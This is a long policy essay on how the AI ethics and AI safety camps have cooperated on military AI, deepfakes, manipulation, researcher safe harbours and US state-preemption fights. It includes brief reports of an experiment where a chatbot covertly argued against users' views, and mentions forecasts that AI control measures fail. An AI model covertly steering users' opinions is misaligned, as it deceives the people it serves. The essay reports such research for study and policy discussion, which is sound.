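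The two conditions match the two camps' concerns fairly well. The ethics camp has long been concerned with mass surveillance, and both camps care about autonomous weapons. But Anthropic's reason for the condition on autonomous weapons differed from that of Stop Killer Robots. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that today's AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. He might therefore drop the condition if the models became reliable enough, while a campaigner who thinks that a machine should never decide to kill would still support it.

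The courts have since disagreed about the government's response. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), describes the rulings. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for what the company had said. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

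A contract would have been a poor substitute for a treaty, since it would have bound only one customer's use of one company's models. The September ruling makes seeking such a contract riskier because, under the majority's reasoning, a supplier may look like a threat if it keeps enough control over its model to enforce a limit. The Pentagon could also buy from a company that asks for no limits.

### Deepfakes, labels and persuasion

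The third area Stix and Maas suggested was policy against AI-enabled disinformation. The ethics camp has reason to want such policy because people use AI to put women's faces into pornography and to deceive voters. The safety camp has a less direct reason, which is that citizens who can't tell what is true may be unable to agree on what to do about a dangerous AI system until it is too late.

People from both camps signed an open letter on deepfakes, *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*, in February 2024. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley whose work on catastrophic risk Stix and Maas had cited, organised it. The several hundred signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had become one of the best-known voices of the safety camp, and Joy Buolamwini, whose research exposed racial and gender bias in commercial face analysis. Oren Etzioni and Stuart Russell, who had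 been on opposite sides of the 2016 argument about Bostrom, also signed.

The signatories wanted governments to criminalize all deepfake child pornography, even where the child is fictional, and to punish anyone who knowingly creates or helps spread harmful deepfakes. They also wanted developers to prevent their products from making such deepfakes, and to be liable if their safeguards are too easy to get around. These demands are specific enough for a legislator to draft into law, and someone could support them without any view about advanced AI.

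In May 2025 the United States enacted the Take It Down Act, which met part of the second demand. The Act made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including images made with AI, and gave websites 48 hours to remove them after a valid complaint. It left out the letter's most far-reaching demand, that developers be liable for weak safeguards. The letter probably deserves little credit for the Act, which had support from victims, large technology companies and the president's wife, and passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2. Some digital rights groups opposed it, fearing that people would use false complaints to remove lawful material.

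Other governments have concentrated on labels. Since September 2025 China has required visible labels and hidden file markings on much AI-made content. The European Union's AI Act set August 2026 as the deadline for requiring people who publish deepfakes to disclose them and companies to make AI-generated material detectable by machine. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to meet the detectability requirement. China's rules also help the government control what people say online, so a labelling law need not come from either camp's concerns.

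Labels tell people where a message came from but don't necessarily make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Nearly everyone believed the label they saw. The messages moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect.

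More recent experiments make the problem look larger. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was better than champion debaters at changing people's minds and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more striking because people may tell a researcher they have changed their minds just to be polite, whereas donating costs them money.

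In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared open and hidden persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 participants. In the hidden version, a chatbot argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without revealing that it was trying to persuade. Over eight weeks, this shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly shifted it by 21 points.

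The participants knew they were using a chatbot, so a label would have given them no new information. The policies that governments have adopted in this area mostly don't address this situation, because they deal mainly with fake images and undisclosed authorship. The stronger effect came from ordinary argument. A law against that would be hard to defend, since the chatbot a fraudster uses to invent a charity may also help a real charity explain honestly why its work matters.

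A rule about accuracy would be more promising, though harder to enforce. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and his colleagues found that chatbots persuaded people mostly by giving them many factual claims. The changes that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make the claims less accurate. The audit law could require companies to test for this before release, which the civil rights lawyer and the safety researcher could both support.

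### Manipulation and the fear of locked-in values

The fourth area overlaps with the third, but Stix and Maas focused here on systems that steer people without their noticing. The ethics camp worries about companies that study their customers closely enough to exploit them. A gambling app, for example, might learn that a user bets most after midnight on payday and send him an offer then.

The safety camp's long-term worry is value lock-in, in which one group or generation uses technology to keep its values dominant indefinitely. For example, a ruling party might control the AI systems that teach children, answer everyone's questions and spot dissidents before they organise. Past dictatorships have ended partly because rulers died, officials defected and people came to want something else. AI systems don't age, and their owners could train them not to defect. If the systems also shaped what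 people wanted, people might never try to replace the party.

The European Union has come closest to the policy Stix and Maas proposed. Article 5 of its AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if four conditions hold:

1. the technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour;
2. it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision;
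3. they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
4. the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines give the example of a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to defraud someone. They distinguish this from lawful persuasion, in which people can see what is going on and decide for themselves.

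The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, three months after Stix and Maas's paper appeared, but it had begun preparing the law well before the paper. In 2019 its High-Level Expert Group had already warned about AI that influences people through subconscious processes. Stix coordinated that group, so any influence she had on the ban more likely came through the group than through the paper. The group also officially brought the two camps together, as its members included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Fanny Hidvégi of the digital rights organisation Access Now.

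Both organisations later argued that the Commission's first draft, which covered only subliminal techniques and only physical or psychological harm, was too narrow. The final Act also covers deceptive techniques, and financial harm can count. The two organisations had called for broader coverage mostly in separate submissions, and many other groups and members of the European Parliament had called for it too.

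The ban has applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, authorities have been able to fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, but not the ban. Enforcement depends largely on national authorities, and many countries missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing them.

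Even a well-staffed authority would find some cases hard to prove. To act against the gambling app, it would have to show that the midnight offer impaired the user's judgment and that he would otherwise have kept his money. The company's records might provide this evidence if the company had tested the offer on some users and not others. Without such a test, the company could argue that he would have gambled anyway because he likes to gamble on payday.

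The ban does much less to prevent lock-in. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government that steered public opinion in the name of security might escape the ban. The law is also aimed mostly at harm to people's health or finances, and someone whose politics have slowly shifted may have suffered neither kind. The preamble recognises harm that builds up over time, but only an ambitious regulator would apply this to a whole society's values.

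Velez and his colleagues found that eight weeks of hidden persuasion achieved little, which is somewhat reassuring. But their chatbot argued about only one policy, and only when the topic came up. A government that controlled schools and search engines would have far more opportunities to persuade people, and many years to use them. Their result is better evidence about a company that secretly slants its chatbot than about lock-in.

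A newer European document is closer to the safety camp's view of manipulation. In July 2025 a group of independent experts, with Bengio among the chairs, completed a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. Its chapter on the most capable models lists harmful manipulation and loss of human control among the four risks that companies must always assess. Nearly a thousand people and organisations, including human rights groups and safety researchers, helped draft the code. Most of the leading Western AI companies signed it, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

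The code is voluntary and bans no particular practice, but companies that follow it must assess and reduce the risk of manipulation. They have to consider what their models could do to large numbers of people before anyone can show that a particular person was harmed, and Article 5 mostly doesn't cover this kind of risk.

The table sets out how each of the four areas stood in late 2026.

| Area | What was done | Did both camps take part? | Position in late 2026 |
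|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing norms | NeurIPS required impact statements in 2020 and moved to a checklist in 2021. Some companies restrict releases and withhold methods. | Yes in the work on impact statements. They had no announced role in the cryptography decision. | A weak norm for conference papers. Companies decide for themselves, sometimes with the US government. |
| Military AI | A long campaign won large UN majorities. Anthropic sought limits on military use of Claude. | Yes, since before 2021. | No treaty. Talks continue in 2027–2028 on an instrument that may not be binding. Courts have split over the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. |
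| Public debate | Open letter on deepfakes in 2024, US law on intimate images in 2025, labelling rules in China and the EU. | Yes in the letter. The laws had many other supporters. | Rules cover some deepfakes and labels, but do little about openly persuasive chatbots. |
| Manipulation and control | EU ban on harmful manipulation, followed by a voluntary code for makers of general-purpose models. | Yes, on an official panel, in separate lobbying and in drafting the code. | The ban applies and carries large fines, but exempts national security and hardly touches value lock-in. |

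## Joint campaigns and statements by the two camps since 2021

People from both camps have also campaigned together on questions outside the four areas that Stix and Maas proposed. Few if any of the organisers used Sunstein's term, and nothing suggests that they took their approach from the 2021 paper, but their campaigns are still examples of the idea and can be used to test it. The test for each campaign is whether the demand was concrete, whether supporters gave different reasons for it, whether they stayed together, and what followed.

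### Protection for people who test AI models

In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect outsiders who study their models in good faith. The leading companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. But according to the Federation of American Scientists, their terms of service still prohibited research on safety and trustworthiness, so anyone who did it risked a ban or a lawsuit.

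DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes the letter's two demands. The first is that companies offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to act against researchers who follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws. The second is that companies let independent reviewers handle researchers' applications, so that a company can't choose its own evaluators.

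These demands are concrete and useful to both camps. Someone who asks an image generator for a thousand pictures of criminals, to see how many are Black, may lose her account just as quickly as someone who tests whether a chatbot will explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Either could look to the company like a customer trying to misuse its product.

ARVA, a nonprofit that supported the letter, drew on the Algorithmic Justice League's work on rewards for people who report harmful algorithms. ARVA hoped that companies would learn, through voluntary protections, to fix the problems these people reported. In *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues emphasised the need for independent checks on models with millions of users.

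The letter had a modest effect. Mearian reported that OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include "academic model safety research" in response to an early draft of the proposal. But almost a year after the White House promises, FAS found that few of the companies had kept them. The letter is also a weak test of whether a coalition can last, because its supporters only had to sign it.

### What two groups of rival forecasters agree on

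Safe harbours won clear support from the safety camp in November 2025, when Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. The article lists eleven points of agreement between the two works. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses humans. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did.

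Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*, belong to the safety camp. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, are harder to place. They are best known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, so they are closer to the ethics camp than to the safety camp, but they are not typical of it.

The list grew out of a two-day workshop that Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended in July 2025, hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The three looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a draft based on conversations with the others, who revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

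The list uses "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. In shortened form, the eleven points are:

1. Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology.
2. Strong AGI, if it came soon, would not be a normal technology.
3. AI will probably reach top scores on most existing benchmarks soon.
4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, in 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
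5. AI will be at least as important as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment.
7. AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems.
8. Transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial.
9. Governments must build the capacity to follow the AI industry.
10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. A secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI out of public view, would be bad, and governments should look out for it.

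The point about transparency and auditing is the most useful to a legislator. It calls for independent audits of models during and after training, stronger whistleblower protection, and safe harbours for researchers. The audit law would implement part of it.

The two groups often support the same position for different reasons. Both want alignment research, along with other controls in case alignment fails. Kapoor and Narayanan expect those other controls to provide much of the protection, while *AI 2027* predicts that they will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. *AI 2027* also says that AI research done by AI could lead to an explosion of new capabilities. Kapoor and Narayanan think a shortage of real-world data, among other things, could prevent one, but they agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous.

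The shared predictions may not last as long as the shared policies. When the article appeared, Lifland's median estimate for strong AGI was 2035. The forecast for 2027 that he and his colleagues made about a year later is hard to reconcile with a relaxed view of this decade. But he, Kapoor and Narayanan can all change their forecasts without changing their views on auditors.

In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor had explained why a "middle ground" between the two outlooks is hard to find. The Asterisk list doesn't depend on one, because to support audits, nobody had to accept that AI will be half as transformative as *AI 2027* suggests. But the authors didn't have to write a law, so they could endorse auditing without deciding who would pay for it or what would happen to a model that failed.

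### Superintelligence and Anthropic

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. So did Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

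The statement lists several concerns, including extinction and the loss of jobs, civil liberties and human control, so people can sign it for different reasons. A trade unionist could sign because of job losses, and a safety researcher because of the risk of extinction.

The statement's demand is less concrete than it looks, because it doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agree, or how an inspector would recognise a superintelligence that a company has only begun to build. Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures, though other signatories may well have thought they were asking for a ban.

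In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed to outlaw superintelligence. According to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), Congress had no timetable for a vote on Sanders's bill or two rival proposals. There is no evidence that the 2025 statement led to the bill, though Sanders could point to its many prominent signatories, who had asked for something similar.

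A statement from November 2026 brought together people who disagree even more, from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want faster AI development. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, organised it and counted over 1,000 signatures within a week, according to its newsletter, *AISN #86* (2026). The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first.

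The signatories agree on a description but not on what to do. A safety researcher who signs may want the government to slow Anthropic down, while an accelerationist may want the government to stop listening to Anthropic's warnings. Since the two could never write a law together, the statement is a poor example of the cooperation Stix and Maas had in mind, although it may have embarrassed Anthropic.

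### The campaign for state AI laws

The largest joint campaign has been against preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In May 2025 a US House committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing nearly all state and local laws that regulate AI, as part of a much larger budget bill. Congress had passed no general AI law, so the ban would have removed most of the existing rules.

About 140 organisations signed NCLC's letter *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). They included the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and Data & Society, which studies the social effects of technology. Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, two groups that campaign for rules on advanced AI, also signed. The letter said states should be free to prevent harms ranging from biased hiring to AI that helps someone make biological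 weapons.

The signatories wrote that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget bill, but that "when it comes to this provision, we are united". Their position closely matches Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreement, though they did not name it.

Both camps had state legislation to defend. States had passed or were considering rules against algorithmic discrimination, which mattered most to the ethics camp. The safety camp had hopes for bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which would require major developers to publish plans for assessing and reducing the risks of their models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

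Many opponents of the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws belonged to neither camp. Seventeen Republican governors objected that Congress was taking away the states' powers without a proper public debate, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wanted states to be able to curb "Big Tech's worst abuses". Even Dario Amodei of Anthropic called a ten-year ban "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

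The ban's supporters tried to divide this opposition. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that senators first rewrote the ban to apply only to states that wanted certain federal broadband money. At the end of June, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a five-year version that exempted child safety laws, among others, unless they placed an "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI.

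More than 130 organisations rejected the new version in a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) published. They argued that a law written to deal with AI burdens AI by design, so the exemption would protect very little. Their example was Tennessee's law against using AI to imitate musicians, which mattered a great deal to Blackburn, a senator from the state. She abandoned the deal on the day of the letter, and the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

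The Future of Life Institute, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the conservative Institute for Family Studies all signed the June letter. The letter is about children, artists and consumers and never mentions catastrophic risk, so the Future of Life Institute endorsed other groups' reasons. The judges Sunstein describes do much the same when they join a modest opinion without adding their own philosophy.

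The vote was a clear victory, but the 99 to 1 margin exaggerates its size. The ban was going to fail once Blackburn withdrew, and even Cruz voted to remove it. How much the two AI camps contributed is also unclear. Public Citizen, a consumer group that took part, credited an alliance of Democrats, Republicans, social conservatives, parents' groups, medical professionals and child protection groups, and did not mention AI safety.

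### The same fight again

In November 2025, supporters of preemption tried again by attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Demand Progress (2025) organised another letter opposing it. Many of the earlier opponents signed, as did the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. Congress left preemption out of the bill.

President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, as described in The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, and states were increasingly regulating AI six months later, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

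In spring 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had helped defeat the original ban, was negotiating with Jay Obernolte, the leading Republican supporter of preemption in the House. In a letter from the Tech Oversight Project (2026), 47 organisations, including Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute, urged her to leave the talks. She stayed in the talks, and in June she and Obernolte published a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft combined new federal rules for advanced AI with a three-year limit on state laws.

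Unlike the 2025 ban, which had offered its opponents nothing in return, this draft offered the safety camp something it wanted. The responses of three of the draft's critics show how this affected the coalition.

Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights organisations, objected that the draft left out civil rights. She warned in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) that faulty AI would leave people "locked out of quality jobs, housing, educational opportunities and health care".

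ArcaMax reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it too weak "to keep Americans safe from the dangers of advanced AI". He would not accept preemption in exchange for it.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of the largest technology companies, was most concerned that the draft would give companies such as OpenAI and Google "more power, not less". She said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

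The three could agree on the low-level principle that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", as Steinhauser put it. This leaves open which protections matter most. They also used each other's reasons. Steinhauser mentioned state laws on child safety, and Haworth mentioned civil rights.

But while the principle required them to reject the draft, it did not specify what would make it acceptable. If Trahan and Obernolte strengthened the safety rules and limited preemption to safety, Steinhauser would have most of what he wanted, but Montoya-Boyer would still have a bill that left out civil rights.

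### From blocking a bill to writing one

Demand Progress gathered more than 130 groups against the June draft, and over 200 state lawmakers from both parties signed a separate letter opposing it (MacKenzie, *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*). One worry was that companies would challenge almost any state AI law in court. Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026) argues that preemption need only make such cases expensive enough for states to give up.

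In their letter, which Check My Ads published, the opponents still asked for "a strong federal floor" on which states could build. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more willing to bargain. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for AI safety so far. But he thought the harm from its preemption clause outweighed the good in the rest, and he wanted Congress to fix it.

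Trahan and Obernolte rewrote the draft in seven weeks. Three Democrats and three Republicans introduced the new version, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23 (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would make the largest developers publish safety plans, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), the bill would override new state laws on those subjects for the most advanced models but mostly leave states free to regulate how people use AI.

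Some opponents then changed sides. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft because its preemption clause was too broad. In *ICYMI*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the group calls the narrower bill "the best proposal (so far)". Encode AI was more cautious, welcoming a "step in the right direction" but noting that important problems remained.

Supporters of the new bill also gave very different reasons. *What They're Saying*, from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, quotes Bullock calling it by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised it as "light-touch" and liked that it would leave most of the industry alone. Public Knowledge wanted "real rules, not voluntary guardrails". They could all support the July text, but they might disagree about any amendment that made it stricter.

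In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a group of organisations made three minimum demands of the Senate. The government, rather than the companies, should set binding safety standards. Advanced models should have to be evaluated by independent auditors. States should keep the right to pass stronger laws.

Only 20 organisations signed, compared with about 140 in May 2025. Thirteen of them, or their sister organisations, had signed at least one of the May and June 2025 letters. Most of the seven newcomers were safety groups, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and FAR.AI. Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies signed, but Data & Society, the Distributed AI Research Institute, the NAACP and the Leadership Conference did not.

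Some names may be missing because the organisers asked fewer groups, but the wording probably mattered too. The letter opens by saying that the most advanced systems present "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". A civil rights group could support all three demands and still be unwilling to sign that sentence. To sign the June 2025 letter, by contrast, the Future of Life Institute had to accept only that AI can hurt children, artists and consumers, which few people dispute.

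### Why blocking is easier

The 2025 ban threatened the state laws that each of its opponents valued. Defeating it would save all of those laws, so the opponents didn't have to decide which ones were worth saving. A coalition that writes a bill has to choose between its members' priorities, and it could lose a member with each choice. The lawyer and the safety researcher, for example, would have to agree on how auditors divide their time between bias and deception.

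A bill is also easier to stop in Congress than to pass, because its opponents need to win at only one stage and its supporters have to win at all of them. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

However, a blocked proposal can return. The coalition defeated preemption in July 2025 and had to fight it again that November and the following June. A single loss could have made many state laws unenforceable for years. A federal law that protected stronger state laws would make such a loss less likely, so a blocking coalition has good reason to try drafting one, even though drafting is harder than blocking.

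Companies can also offer lawmakers draft bills. In October 2026 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A coalition that can only oppose bills might stop such a bill, but it would have no alternative to offer a legislator who wants to vote for an AI bill.

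### Three bills in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim calls "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

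| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, liability for harm that models do to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
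| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act gave different reasons for supporting it when they released an outline in November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says, "No industry gets to police itself." Maloy favors having "an outside set of eyes" on the companies' work and leaving room for Utah, her state, to set its own safeguards. Beyer cites recent AI incidents and warnings from experts.

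Jacobs and Maloy rely on almost the same modest reason that the civil rights lawyer and the safety researcher could give for the audit law. A Democrat who distrusts large companies and a Republican who wants clear rules and strong states can both accept that reason.

Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, combines concerns from both camps. He writes that he has heard for years about an existential threat from AI, and that Congress must not repeat its failure to regulate social media. He also favours independent monitors inside the companies. Trahan, defending the July version of her bill, said Congress needed to act "before the next major incident".

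The campaign against preemption probably helped to keep it out of these bills, but this was easier because the Democrats had just won control of the next Congress, which weakened the Republicans who wanted preemption. Leaving preemption out may also have reduced Republican support for the bills. Obernolte had co-led the July version of the FRONTIER Act but was not formally a sponsor of the revised one, though Trahan said they were still talking. That left the SAFE AI Act as the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor.

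Some of the bills' requirements may take effect even if the bills don't pass. Hashim and his colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. A White House order can take effect sooner, but a later president can withdraw it.

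The bills favour the safety camp. Jacobs said she worried about dangers to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security, and none of the three sponsors mentioned discrimination. The civil rights lawyer gains mainly from what the bills don't change. A state could still require companies to test their hiring and housing software for bias, but she would have to win that rule state by state.

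## How agreement without shared reasons can fail

After a joint bill passes, its supporters still disagree about what they set aside to write it. Stix and Maas conceded that this could cause trouble in three ways. The agreement might break down when circumstances change. Because it is only a stopgap, it might cut short a debate that would have led both camps to a better policy. Or the camps might agree on principles so vague that nobody has to do anything, which Stix and Maas thought would be the worst of both worlds.

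### A threshold that could go out of date

Several AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. A company that releases a model above the threshold must publish a report on it. If the company also has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

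People could support this threshold for different reasons. A safety researcher could treat computation as a rough measure of danger, because more computation had usually produced more capable models. A civil rights lawyer who wants powerful companies held accountable could like that only a handful of very rich companies would cross it. Someone who gives away small models could accept it because it didn't apply to them. In 2025 they didn't have to choose among these reasons, because each one supported covering roughly the same few companies.

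Better algorithms could make training computation a poor measure of a model's danger. Suppose a company trains one of the world's most capable models with fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 53's reporting duty would not cover that model, even if it were as dangerous as any model above the threshold. The duty could still cover an older, weaker model trained with more computation.

To repair the threshold, its supporters would have to decide what it was for. If it was meant to measure danger, they should replace it with tests of what a model can do. If it was meant to hold powerful companies to account, they could base it on revenue or the number of people a model affects. The man with the small models may prefer to keep the current threshold. Dworkin warned that judges can't know in advance when they will need a theory, and the same is true of people who write laws.

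Even people who agree about everything can write a bad number into a rule, but if they share a theory, they know what they are trying to achieve when they correct it. SB 53 does give its supporters some guidance, because its text is mostly about catastrophic risk. It also requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and the law's wording will support the safety camp in those reviews.

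### Ending the debate too soon

Suppose the two camps campaign for the audit law and it passes. If they had argued for another year, they might have discovered that both preferred a law that made companies liable for the harm their models cause and required them to carry insurance. The lawyer would like it because rejected tenants could get compensation. The researcher would like it because an insurer facing enormous claims would look hard for signs of deception before covering a model. Once the audit law is in force, companies can answer any call for liability by saying that auditors have already checked their products.

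Stix and Maas recommended incompletely theorized agreements only for disputes that seemed unlikely to end soon, but they admitted that people could misjudge this. A misjudgment does less harm if only the lobbyists stop arguing, because researchers from both camps can continue the debate in journals and at conferences, and the audits would give them new evidence. It does more harm if people avoid the subject everywhere for fear of splitting the coalition.

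### Vague principles, and a remedy that only partly works

Stix and Maas illustrated vagueness by contrasting a statement that developers should ensure responsible AI development with a certification scheme that names particular safety tests. Anyone can sign the statement, because it doesn't tell a company what to do. If a coalition settles for it, the members stop examining their differences, because they seem to agree, and they get no policy in return.

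The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 comes close to this kind of failure. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed it at a summit in Britain. It affirms that AI should be safe, trustworthy and responsible, and it mentions bias and privacy as well as catastrophic harm, so each camp can find its own concerns in it. No company had to change a product because of it. It still had some use. The governments at the summit also backed an international scientific report on AI risks and agreed to meet again, and either China or the United States might not have signed a more demanding text.

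Stix and Maas propose keeping agreements close to concrete policies that somebody can carry out. This reduces vagueness almost by definition, but it doesn't keep a debate from ending too soon, and it can make an agreement more likely to break. For example, the threshold in SB 53 is a specific number, which better algorithms could make obsolete. A duty on developers of "the most capable models" would avoid this problem, but a company could not be sure whether the duty applied to it.

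The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that line after considering, among other things, what the model can do and how many people and businesses use it. Officials could therefore cover a small but dangerous model for the safety camp's reason, and a weaker but very widely used one for a reason closer to the ethics camp's. The Act doesn't rank these considerations, much as Congress didn't rank the aims of punishment for the sentencing commission. This discretion makes the agreement less brittle, but it leaves officials to decide which considerations matter most, which the legislators avoided doing.

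### When everyone is wrong, or someone is missing

Concrete wording doesn't help if the policy is a mistake. Sunstein thought incompletely theorized agreements helped keep a society stable, but he also warned that everyone who joins one may be wrong, and that they may have left out a reasonable person who would have objected.

Both things arguably happened with American policy on "conflict minerals". In 2010 Congress told companies to investigate and disclose whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours. Supporters, from the conservative Republican senator Sam Brownback to progressive human rights groups, hoped to cut off money to armed groups. Many buyers found it easier to stop buying from the region, and miners who had nothing to do with the militias lost their income. In 2014 about 70 researchers and activists,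 a number of them Congolese, published an open letter criticising the policy and calling for better consultation with the communities it affected. Its defenders reply that armed groups now earn less from some of these minerals.

That coalition was broad, but only among Americans who cared about Congo, and they weren't the people who would lose their jobs. The audit law might similarly suit both AI camps while ruling out a university group that gives away its models and can't afford an auditor. The camps' agreement with each other wouldn't show them that the law excluded such a group.

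### A rule can win while its reasons lose

Suppose a regulator's three commissioners, A, B and C, must decide whether to require audits. A supports the requirement only because of present harms such as discrimination. B supports it only because of possible catastrophe. C accepts neither reason and votes against the requirement.

| | Do present harms justify audits? | Does catastrophic risk justify audits? | Require audits? |
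|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

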